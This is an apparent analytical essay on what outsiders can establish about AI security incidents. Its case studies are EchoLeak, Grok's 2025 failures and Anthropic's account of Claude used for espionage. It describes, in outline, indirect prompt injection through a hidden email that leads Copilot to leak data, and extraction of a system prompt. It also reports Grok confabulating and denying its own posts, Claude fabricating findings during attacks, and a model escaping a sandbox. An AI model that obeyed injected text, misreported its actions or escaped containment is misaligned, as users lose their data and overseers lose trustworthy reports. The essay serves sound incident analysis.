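# Zero-access security analysis: what public information can establish about an AI system's failures

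## What an outside analyst has and lacks

Zero-access analysis is the study of an incident by someone who has neither the system's internal records nor its developer's cooperation. The term is not an established one and the practice has no settled method, but it is common. When an AI system plays a part in a security incident, reporters, security researchers, customers and legislators want to know what happened, and most of them have to work from the public record, which is everything about the incident that anyone can read or observe, such as company statements, press reports, published code and settings, and traces on public websites.

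The databases that researchers consult draw largely on the same material. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents in a table updated to July 2026. They found that most used press articles rather than reports from the companies concerned. The largest, an OECD monitor, held more than 16,600 entries.

An analyst with no inside access may still be able to use the system. Anyone with an account can question a commercial chatbot, and a subscriber can probe a product for months. But they don't have the record of what the system did when the failure occurred. Experiments on a live product are good evidence of what it can do, but much weaker evidence of what it did during a particular failure.

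### What an investigator with access would use

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what a proper investigation of an incident involving an AI agent would need. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out tasks over many steps. The paper adapts an approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's slip to the conditions and management decisions behind it.

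The paper sorts causes into three types. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They are the data and human feedback that shaped the model, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's message) and the scaffolding (ordinary software that passes text between model, user and tools). Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and include the task, the available tools and any web pages or emails the agent read. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks an input, misreads its significance, chooses a poor course of action or carries out a sound choice wrongly. The paper cautions that "cognitive" refers here to flaws visible in outputs and behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

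Each type of cause calls for different evidence. An activity log records an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and it may include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they act. System documentation covers how the developer built the agent and includes change logs for each new version. Information about tools covers which ones the agent had, what they allowed it to do and what state they were in. The table summarizes which evidence Ezell and colleagues propose for each type of cause.

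| Information | Bears on system factors | Bears on contextual factors | Bears on cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts and outside content, such as emails | no | yes | no |
| Logs of the scaffolding's components | yes | no | no |
| Reasoning text, responses and actions, time stamps | yes | yes | yes |
| System documentation and change logs | yes | no | no |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | no | yes | no |
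| Run settings and access to the model, mainly for re-running the incident | yes | yes | yes |

Prompts, manuals and change logs can point to a system or contextual factor, but to identify a cognitive error, an investigator needs the model's reasoning and actions, or the means to run the incident again. Outsiders can sometimes see the actions, when an agent posts or publishes something. Incident databases depend on voluntary reports and news articles and, according to the paper, usually lack the model's reasoning.

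Reports on security incidents need still more information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and it regards the framework of Ezell and colleagues as one for non-security incidents. It adds to that framework every read and write of the agent's memory, since an attacker may have tampered with it earlier; a record of who delegated what to whom; and the messages that agents exchange. It also separates the tools an agent could have used from the tools it did use. This distinction matters to anyone working from public documents, because a product's documentation usually lists the possible tools, and an outsider can easily mistake that list for evidence of which ones the agent used.

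Even an analyst with access to a developer's logs may find evidence missing, partly because developers delete old logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated text may be in an agent's working context only briefly, and that a compromised agent may alter the logs.

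Good records can also stop short of the answer. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, work through a case in which an analyst has both the log and the source code of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that had produced a research summary with false information in it. The log was enough to rule out two of three suspected causes, an invention by the model and tampered web pages, which left a poisoned store of documents. But it did not record individual function calls. After pruning 1,895 candidates with the log's help, the analyst still faced 1,518 places in the code where the bad content could have come in, and hours of reading. (The paper's own tool, built for this problem, found the right entry point in all eight incidents on which its authors tried it.)

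Sometimes the developer does not know why a system failed either. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, and OpenAI, which had its own records, said only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. A later record, meaning evidence that comes out after an outsider has made a claim, is therefore a check on the claim but does not always settle it.

### EchoLeak

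Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Goldman (2025) first reported the flaw in Fortune on 11 June 2025, in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim Security, the start-up that discovered it, named it EchoLeak. An attacker could extract a company's private data by sending one of its staff an email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the email along with the rest of the user's mail, followed the instructions and drew on internal files, without the user having to click on anything. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a model will read and the model treats the text as instructions.

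Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. So the discovery was also made from outside, using the running product and without Microsoft's records. It succeeded because the team was trying to find out what Copilot could be made to do.

Strictly speaking, EchoLeak was a vulnerability, although Ezell and colleagues call it an incident. Bieringer and colleagues use "AI security incident" only for an event in which a breach of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability leads to harm, and no victim of EchoLeak is publicly known.

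The official notices establish little, though most of it is solid. CVE is the international catalogue of software flaws, and GCVE (2025), a public database that carries its records, has the full EchoLeak entry. The one-sentence description says that an "Ai command injection" could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The entry has no version number, only a tag for a service that runs exclusively on the vendor's machines. Microsoft filed the entry itself, and no party had more reason to deny the flaw, so its existence is not in serious doubt. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment three days after publication, which lists "Exploitation: none".

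Even so, some of the labels depend on judgement or have changed over time. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. The scores differ because the two disagreed about whether an attack reached beyond Copilot to other components and whether it could alter data as well as expose it. The technical classification also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the record as it stood that August, lists the flaw under command injection. Microsoft's entry, as updated in February 2026, lists it under the broader category of injection and gives no reason for the change. An analyst who had based an argument about the mechanism on the narrower label would have had to withdraw it.

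Ezell and colleagues could fill in all three of their categories from public information, but not equally well. The contextual factor is the best established. An attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot had permission to read, though the paper notes that the email content that would trigger the failure is poorly characterised. The paper also lists a system factor, scaffolding that neither filtered the malicious input nor caught the harmful output. This is an inference from the attack's success, which shows that any filters failed to stop it. Public information can't establish whether a filter misread the email, flagged it to no effect or never ran on that path.

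The published evidence does not show which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Copilot's behaviour would have been the same in either case, but the remedies differ. Gruss's explanation was that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process". This plausibly explains why attacks of this kind are possible at all, but not why this one got past the defences that Gruss said Microsoft had placed at several points along the path.

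A month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published a general account of its defences against indirect prompt injection, including hardened system prompts, a classifier that looks for malicious text, and controls on which data an assistant can reach. The post does not mention EchoLeak, and a reader cannot tell from it which of these defences were active in Copilot when Aim broke in, which failed, or what the patch changed.

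Ezell and colleagues write that to answer those questions, investigators would need logs with the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs; the model's reasoning text; and the documentation and change logs for the defences and the patch. Gruss said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further security problems around the flaw in May. It is therefore fair to ask whether the final repair was complete, but without the patch records, outsiders have to take the answer on trust. They also cannot rerun the original attack, because the old version of Copilot existed only on Microsoft's servers.

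### Six kinds of claim

The statement "An email hacked Copilot" combines several claims, which do not all need the same evidence. Six kinds of claim recur in public accounts of AI incidents, and EchoLeak provides an example of each.

| Kind of claim | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did it happen? | Researchers got Copilot to give up private data. |
| Sequence | In what order? | Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found more problems in May. |
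| Mechanism | By what technical route? | Hidden instructions in an email entered the text that Copilot processed. |
| Cause | Why was it possible? | The model could not tell the planted commands from its user's requests. |
| Extent | How large was it? | No customer lost data. |
| Actor and motive | Who or what did it, and to what end? | Aim's researchers did it, to find weaknesses and develop protections. |

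The public record supports some of these examples much better than others. Both the finder and the vendor say that the failure occurred. The sequence of events comes almost entirely from Gruss. The only outside support for it is modest: the CVE record has a reservation date of 9 April 2025, so somebody was processing the flaw in the month of the first attempted fix. The mechanism is well attested in outline, but the details are vague. The claim about extent depends on Microsoft alone. The claim about cause is one of two explanations that remain possible, so a careful writer would not assert it.

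The two kinds of claim that people most often confuse are mechanism and cause. A mechanism is the route by which a failure happens, and an outsider who can reproduce that route has good evidence for it. The cause is why the route was open, which usually lies in a design decision, a training choice or a missing check that only the developer can document. Recording each kind of claim separately, for example in a claim ledger (a dated list of claims with their sources), makes it harder to mistake strong evidence for one kind for evidence of another.

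### Weighing public evidence

Much public evidence about an incident is consistent with a claim without doing much to support it. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

To update the odds on a claim, an analyst multiplies them by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a developer's faulty update caused an incident, and the developer then declines to comment. Developers usually decline, so the probability of that might be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio is 1.125, which raises the odds to 0.281 to 1 and the probability to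 about 22%. If the developer instead quietly withdraws the update within the hour, the probability of that might be 0.9 if the update was at fault and 0.05 if it was not. The ratio is then 18, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 1 and the probability to about 82%.

Both pieces of evidence have a 0.9 probability if the claim is true. They differ only in how likely each would be if the claim were false, which people tend to leave out. Evidence that merely fits a claim adds up slowly. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 would raise the analyst's probability only from 20% to about 45%. For the two explanations of Copilot's compliance, the ratio is exactly 1 because compliance is certain under both, so knowing that it complied doesn't change the odds between them.

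All these inputs are estimates, and reasonable people may disagree about them. A rough calculation is still worth doing because it requires the analyst to put a number on how likely the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were wrong.

An analyst can multiply ratios in this way only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Public reports often are not, because several may rest on one underlying source, which is the problem of shared origin. Five independent reports with a ratio of 3 each multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which would raise the probability of a claim from 20% to about 98%. If five outlets repeat one statement, their reports count as one piece of evidence and multiply the odds by 3 only once, which would raise the probability to about 43%.

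A search for the claim that EchoLeak harmed nobody turns up four articles that all rely on Microsoft. Fortune reported the claim, and The Decoder, a technology site, cited what Microsoft had told Fortune. Windows Central reported Microsoft's assurance that no bad actor had reached sensitive data, and credited Fortune elsewhere in the same piece. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cited Microsoft's disclosure for the similar statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Likewise, an incident database entry compiled from a news story makes the story more convenient to consult but adds no support for it.

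Reports can also partly share an origin. Two journalists may each have spoken to a different employee, but both employees had read the same internal memo. Together, the two reports are then stronger evidence than one report but weaker than two independent ones. An outsider who cannot see the chain of sources would be wise to treat them as closer to one.

An argument from silence infers that something did not exist or happen because no source mentions it. Its strength depends on how likely a mention would have been if the thing were real. Let r be the probability that it would have reached the public record if it were real. If silence is certain when it is not real, then silence multiplies the odds that it is real by a likelihood ratio of 1 − r.

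If r is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7, and a claim at even odds falls only to about 41%. If r is 0.95, the multiplier is 0.05, and the same claim falls to about 5%. For a day-long failure of Copilot for every customer, r would be near 0.95, since thousands of people would have complained in public. For secret use of EchoLeak before the patch, r is near 0.3 or lower, because in Gruss's account Copilot hid where its instructions had come from, and a victim would have had little to notice. The absence of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the flaw.

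The formula assumes there are no false reports. Where false reports are common, someone may report the fact even when it is absent, so the multiplier becomes (1 − r) / (1 − f), where f is the probability of a false report. This weakens the argument from silence further. If f equals r, the multiplier is 1 and silence is not evidence either way.

Microsoft's denial is testimony, which is a different kind of evidence from silence. Its value depends on whether the company searched its logs for signs of the attack and how far back those logs went. Microsoft addressed neither point in its statement to Fortune. CISA's entry of "none" for exploitation does not settle either point, because the agency can record only exploitation it has heard of.

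The seven cases below come from 2025 and 2026, and each depends on a different kind of public evidence. For xAI's chatbot Grok, outsiders had the bot's outputs and its published instructions. For an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, they had little beyond Anthropic's own account, and for failures inside Amazon and Meta they had journalists' reports based on unnamed sources. After an agent attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for Python, people tried to judge from its public writings whether they came from a machine or a person. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos model got out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems, commentators reasoned from the system's design. The main difficulty with a run of breaches during AI evaluations in 2026 is counting them. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, allows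 a comparison of what people could establish before and after OpenAI opened its records.

Most of the seven cases have a later record that can confirm or overturn at least some of what outsiders claimed. Choosing cases for that reason skews the sample, because incidents that somebody later documented are probably not typical. Nobody knows how well outside analysts did when no record came out.

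## Grok in May and July 2025: inferring a cause from outputs and published instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, so outsiders can watch its failures as they happen. It had two large failures in 2025. During the first, in May, outsiders had little evidence except Grok's replies. By the second, in July, xAI was publishing Grok's system prompt, and many outsiders blamed a sentence in it that xAI's later explanation did not mention.

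### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that had asked Grok for a player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm another player's salary and got a discussion of an anti-apartheid song and violence against white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, so later analysis depends on copies saved by users and reporters.

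Users had not steered Grok toward the subject, since their questions had nothing to do with it. A fault in Grok's search was harder to exclude. White South Africans were in the news because the Trump administration was taking them in as refugees, and Grok could have picked up the subject from recent posts. But a search fault should bring in different material for different questions, and Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points. She told the Associated Press, in a story that Newsday carried, that the answers were clearly "hard-coded".

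The sudden shift in Grok's politics also suggested an edit to its system prompt, because retraining a model takes much longer than editing its instructions. The AI researcher Matthew Guzdial made a similar argument in 404 Media's story.

Users also asked Grok the question. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that one of Grok's answers was that xAI had told it to accept the claim of genocide. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reported that Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, had got Grok to produce a "verbatim" system prompt containing such an instruction. Futurism warned that the text might be invented, and noted that Grok had cited users' tweets and press reports as evidence of tampering.

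Late on 15 May xAI confirmed the main inference. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. (California was on daylight time, so the "PST" label leaves the hour slightly uncertain.) Golbeck was right that somebody had put the subject there, but "hard-coded" was a loose description, because the model still composes each reply when given an instruction of this kind.

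xAI's admission that somebody had changed the prompt is credible because it was embarrassing for the company to make. Its claim that the change was "unauthorized" is less credible, because it moved the blame from the company to an individual and outsiders can't check it. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. That history makes weak internal controls more plausible, but it doesn't show that the May edit lacked approval.

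Much else stayed unknown. In the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had circumvented its code review but did not explain how. xAI promised checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, which implies that an employee made the change, and *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that an unnamed employee did. The company did not name the person or give a motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it did not say what had happened to the people involved. Futurism suggested that Musk was the kind of person who would do such a thing, but this is an argument from character, and nothing in xAI's statement supports it.

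In the same month, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and according to The Decoder, xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May edit was responsible. xAI did not release the inserted text either, so Tufekci's version cannot be checked against it.

### The sentence that outsiders blamed in July

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated history of every edit. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies it checked that made their system prompts public.

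On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". People who looked at the GitHub history found a recent edit that seemed to explain this. xAI had added a sentence telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* put the edit at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, with a caveat about non-public changes. Fortune (2025), which quoted Lucas Hansen, a programmer who runs an AI education non-profit, gave the day as Monday. xAI deleted the sentence on Tuesday evening.

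Several outsiders inferred that the update had caused the behaviour. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour "appeared to stem from" it. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick blamed the same instruction in a post that Ars Technica cited in *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. On 10 July, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, gave as his "best guess" that instruction and another to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

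Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that on 12 July xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the bot, which it said had added a set of old instructions to Grok's input for 16 hours. The earlier guess was still reasonable, because the sentence was new and seemed to fit the behaviour, and xAI withdrew it when the trouble started. The table combines xAI's times with the reported history of the published prompt. The entries for 4 and 5 July come from The Daily Dot.

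| Pacific time, July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" |
| 5 July | Date of the earliest odd replies that users later circulated |
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" sentence to the published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | The upstream code change takes effect |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables Grok on X |
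| 8 July, evening (Eastern) | xAI deletes the sentence from the published prompt |
| 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation |

xAI's times are consistent with each other, since 11 p.m. to 3:13 p.m. is a little over 16 hours. They also put the code change about 31 hours after the published edit. If the published sentence had been enough to produce the behaviour, the worst replies should have begun on Sunday evening. The replies from 5 July, if users dated them correctly, came before both changes, so neither can explain them.

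Deleting the sentence did not help identify the cause, because xAI took the whole bot offline at about the same time and nobody could observe the effect of the deletion alone. If the bot had stayed online and the behaviour had stopped, that would have been good evidence that the sentence caused it.

### The instructions xAI named

xAI said that it had found the responsible lines by ablation, a method in which engineers remove parts of the input and check whether the fault disappears. Willison quotes the three it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

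The first of these lines resembles the sentence outsiders had blamed, but it is worded differently and comes from a different place. Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was absent from the entire history of the published prompts. Outsiders were therefore right to suspect an instruction and partly right about its content, but they had identified the wrong one, and the published record could not have led them to the right one. The record did slightly support xAI's claim that the instructions were old, because the added set also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as the prompts released in May had.

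xAI's account is not conclusive either. It published no ablation results, and it did not say whether the "politically incorrect" sentence contributed, though by the public record that sentence was in force throughout the 16 hours. The explanation had also changed. CBS News reported a statement on 8 July about improving the model's training, and a post by Musk the next day saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The version of 12 July is much more detailed and fits Musk's remark. It also exonerates the underlying language model, which was convenient for a company that had released its new model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July.

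The programmer Ian Bicking raised a more basic objection to blaming any prompt. In a comment that Willison added to his post, Bicking found it "very credulous" to explain the episode by a prompt update, since a prompt tweak doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, took nearly the opposite view, saying in PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

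Both explanations can be right because they answer different questions. One is why Grok changed that week, which must be explained by something else that changed that week, such as an instruction. The other is why a few instructions could have that effect on Grok, which depends on how xAI trained and tested the model. xAI said almost nothing about that in its statement. An analyst who writes that "the prompt caused it" should say which question they are answering.

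### Why a published prompt is only part of the system

Grok's input on X includes the system prompt, anything other software adds to it, the thread in which a user has tagged the bot, and whatever its searches return. Its response also depends on its training, and its output may also be filtered. xAI said on 8 July that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, which describes a control outside the prompt. The GitHub repository showed only a copy of the system prompt. Willison observed that xAI updated the repository by hand, so the live bot may have changed at a different time from the published copy.

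When a behaviour appears soon after an edit, the timing is moderate evidence that the edit caused it. Companies tend to change several parts of a product together, and Musk had announced an improved Grok two days before the edit. Some published edit would probably have preceded the failure whatever its cause, so the likelihood ratio is low.

Published prompts make experiments possible. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API for developers, using the system prompts that xAI had applied at different dates. In one example reported by The Decoder, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to choose under the 16 May prompt but took a position under the early July prompt. This is better evidence than a coincidence of dates, because the reporters changed the instructions themselves and observed the effect. The test shows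 that the published edits could shift Grok's political answers, but not that they could produce "MechaHitler", since it included neither the added instructions nor the threads on X.

A test through the API may also be a poor guide to the product most people use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Grok 4 to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, both on the website and through the API. In October 2025 the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The API's average was 24.8 both times. The paper concludes that xAI silently changed the website's configuration. That is likely, but it is also an outsider's inference. The nearest thing to confirmation is a post Musk shared on 7 November, which cited unnamed xAI sources about a prompt update.

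Publishing the code as well would be of limited help. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the software that X has released for ranking and filtering posts. The code shows which mechanisms exist, but most of their settings are neutral or off by default, so a reader can't tell how strongly the mechanisms act. The code calls outside services to do the decisive calculations. One of these services has Grok label posts as "slop" or "spam", but the release doesn't define either term.

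### What a model's account of its instructions is worth

Models can copy text from their input accurately, so asking one to repeat its system prompt can work. The input may not explain why the model behaved in a certain way, but a model asked for a reason will often produce a plausible explanation anyway, which is called confabulation.

Grok repeatedly gave accounts of its own behavior that outsiders could not rely on. In July it said Musk had removed its "woke filters", whereas xAI said that code had added instructions. Grok also wrote a reply about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk. After the reply disappeared, Grok denied ever posting it, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, though people had kept copies. A chatbot has no memory of its earlier posts unless software supplies them, so its denial was not evidence that the post never existed. In May, Grok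 told some users that xAI had instructed it to accept the genocide claim, then flatly denied this when CNBC asked, in a reply quoted by eWeek. Both answers may have been true when Grok gave them, if xAI had removed the instruction in between, but an outsider could not tell from the answers.

Research on self-report supports the same conclusion. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared ways of predicting how models behave on nine measures, including sycophancy and the gaming of rewards. Models' answers to abstract questions about themselves scored an average of 0.04, while a prediction based on how models generally behave, made without consulting the model, scored 0.53. Even when a model had its own measured history, it predicted itself less well (0.19) than a separate analyst with the same history (0.28). *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that one model's self-descriptions depended on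 how the question was framed. Asked directly, it denied being conscious 23 times out of 25, but a formatting instruction alone reversed a third of its verdicts. These results are reasons to distrust a model's explanations and to treat them separately from its quotations of its prompt, which neither result concerns.

Willison, an outsider, used both kinds of evidence well when he investigated Grok 4. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt and could see the search for Musk's posts in the steps the product displays. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk, which was evidence against the simplest explanation, that it had been instructed to follow him. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should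 one support", Grok ran different searches and wrote a long comparison instead. He guessed that the model searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

On 15 July xAI gave almost the same explanation. It added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and The Decoder reported that a fix to the underlying model was also coming. Willison had used Grok to recover text and tested his explanation against what Grok did, without asking it for its reasons.

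Repeated extraction is good evidence when separate sessions, with differently worded requests, return the same text down to its incidental details, because a model is unlikely to invent the same long passage repeatedly. But Grok searches the web and X, so once an alleged prompt is in circulation, separate sessions can all find and recite it. xAI described a fault of this kind in Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched for one and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison raised the same problem with Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, whose apparent system prompt may have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt retrieved by a search. Extractions are more reliable when search is turned off or no version of the prompt has appeared online. Analysts can also ask for an instruction they have made up. If the model recites it, its other recitations are unreliable too.

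By these standards, the prompt that Tufekci obtained in May was weak evidence of the exact wording, because it came from a single exchange in which Grok was already citing tweets and news reports about itself. In July, the added instructions were part of Grok's input on X for 16 hours. A user who asked Grok for them during that time might have recovered them, even though they could not be recovered from the GitHub history.

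## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025: relying on the developer's account

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Outsiders had almost nothing of their own to examine, unlike in the Grok case, where the failures were public and anyone could collect the replies. The argument that followed was mostly about how far to believe Anthropic.

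### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic gave its full account in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and published a shorter post with the same title. It calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002, one of its own labels for people it has caught misusing AI. Anthropic says it detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions".

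The group built its own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming tasks. People chose the targets. The framework gave Claude technical jobs, such as mapping a network or sorting stolen data, and Claude did them with widely available security tools. People approved the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and said it believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

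The post first said that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak. Within a day, on 14 November, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The original figure was several hundred times higher. The full report already gave the lower rate, so anyone could have found the discrepancy by comparing the two documents, without access to Anthropic's records.

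### The critics' case

Security companies that report on a hacking group usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that others can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, and The Stack, a technology news site, collected complaints about the omission. A security specialist who writes as djnn listed what such a report normally contains, including domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and advice on who is at risk, and found none of it in Anthropic's report.

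Indicators help defenders and also let outsiders check a report. If Anthropic had published the address of one server, thousands of companies could have searched their logs for it, and other security firms could have compared it with addresses used by groups they already track. Anthropic also named no victims or tools and gave no grounds for blaming China. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the outlet asked for technical information and got no answer.

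A month before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity had shown that a company could publish evidence for this kind of claim. It reported on a group, believed to be linked to China, that it thought was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity published indicators and explained that it suspected a model because of the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns.

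Anthropic also had something to gain. It ends the report by advising security teams to try AI for defence, which is a use of its own product. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, alleged that Anthropic was frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun had an interest too. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had promoted a Claude model's skill at finding software flaws with an example in which the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

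The security researcher Kevin Beaumont took the argument furthest, writing that the lack of indicators "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out". This is an argument from silence, which can lower confidence in the account without coming close to refuting it. Suppose a company that had exaggerated would always leave indicators out, and a company that had not would leave them out half the time. Their absence would then halve the odds that the account is accurate, and a reader who was 80% confident in it would drop to 67%.

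Some indicators would have been of little use anyway, because the group relied on standard open-source tools that leave the same traces when a company tests its own defences. Server addresses would have been more useful, and Anthropic probably had some that it could have published, since it describes servers that received signals back from the targets.

### Reasons to give the account some credit

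Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons to leave such details out. A breached organisation may not want its customers to know, and a precise description can identify it even without its name. Investigators may also want to keep their findings from the hackers. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, which fits both explanations, but it doesn't give either as its reason.

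Anthropic's later practice weakens the excuse somewhat. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provided indicators for several groups, including one that the company linked to Russian espionage against Ukrainian and other European governments. So Anthropic can publish indicators even when it suspects a state. Outsiders can't tell whether its policy had changed since November 2025 or the earlier case had some special constraint.

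Another reply is that only Anthropic held the logs of what the hackers had asked Claude to do. If people refuse to take a developer's word about the misuse of its own service, they will often have no account at all. This is a good reason to read the report closely, but it isn't evidence that the report is true. A better reason to believe the report is that other people held evidence that could have contradicted it. About 30 targets had their own network records, and Anthropic had passed information to authorities and other companies, so inventing the campaign outright would have been reckless.

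Statements against interest, which are claims that hurt the person who makes them, deserve extra weight because people seldom invent things to their own disadvantage. xAI made such a statement when it admitted that somebody had altered Grok's prompt. Anthropic likewise admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the attacks. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

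A writer whose only aim was to advertise Claude's power would have left out the admission that it made things up, so the admission counts against the crudest version of the critics' case, that the report was simply marketing. But it damaged Anthropic less than it might seem, because everyone in the field already knew that language models do this, and Anthropic could present the fault as reassuring by calling it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The shorter post also describes the fault more mildly, using "occasionally" but not "frequently".

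The admission that hackers misused Claude is harder to classify. It embarrasses a company that sells itself on safety, but Anthropic also says in the same report that, with the right setup, such systems can do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, which flatters its product. It makes sense to ask whether each claim hurts Anthropic, and not to trust the surrounding claims more because of one damaging admission.

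The fabrications cast some doubt on the number of successful intrusions. Claude documented the attacks as they happened, so some of the "successes" in the logs may be only Claude's claims. Anthropic says it validated a handful of intrusions but doesn't say how. The number is reliable if the victims confirmed the break-ins, but not if Anthropic's staff relied on what Claude had written.

### Sorting the claims

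The table applies the six kinds of claim to Anthropic's account.

| Kind of claim | What Anthropic claimed | How well the public record supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | People used Claude for hacking, and Anthropic banned their accounts | Well. Anthropic has first-hand knowledge of both, and others could have contradicted an invention |
| Sequence | Detection in mid-September, then ten days of investigation | On Anthropic's word alone, with no obvious reason to doubt it |
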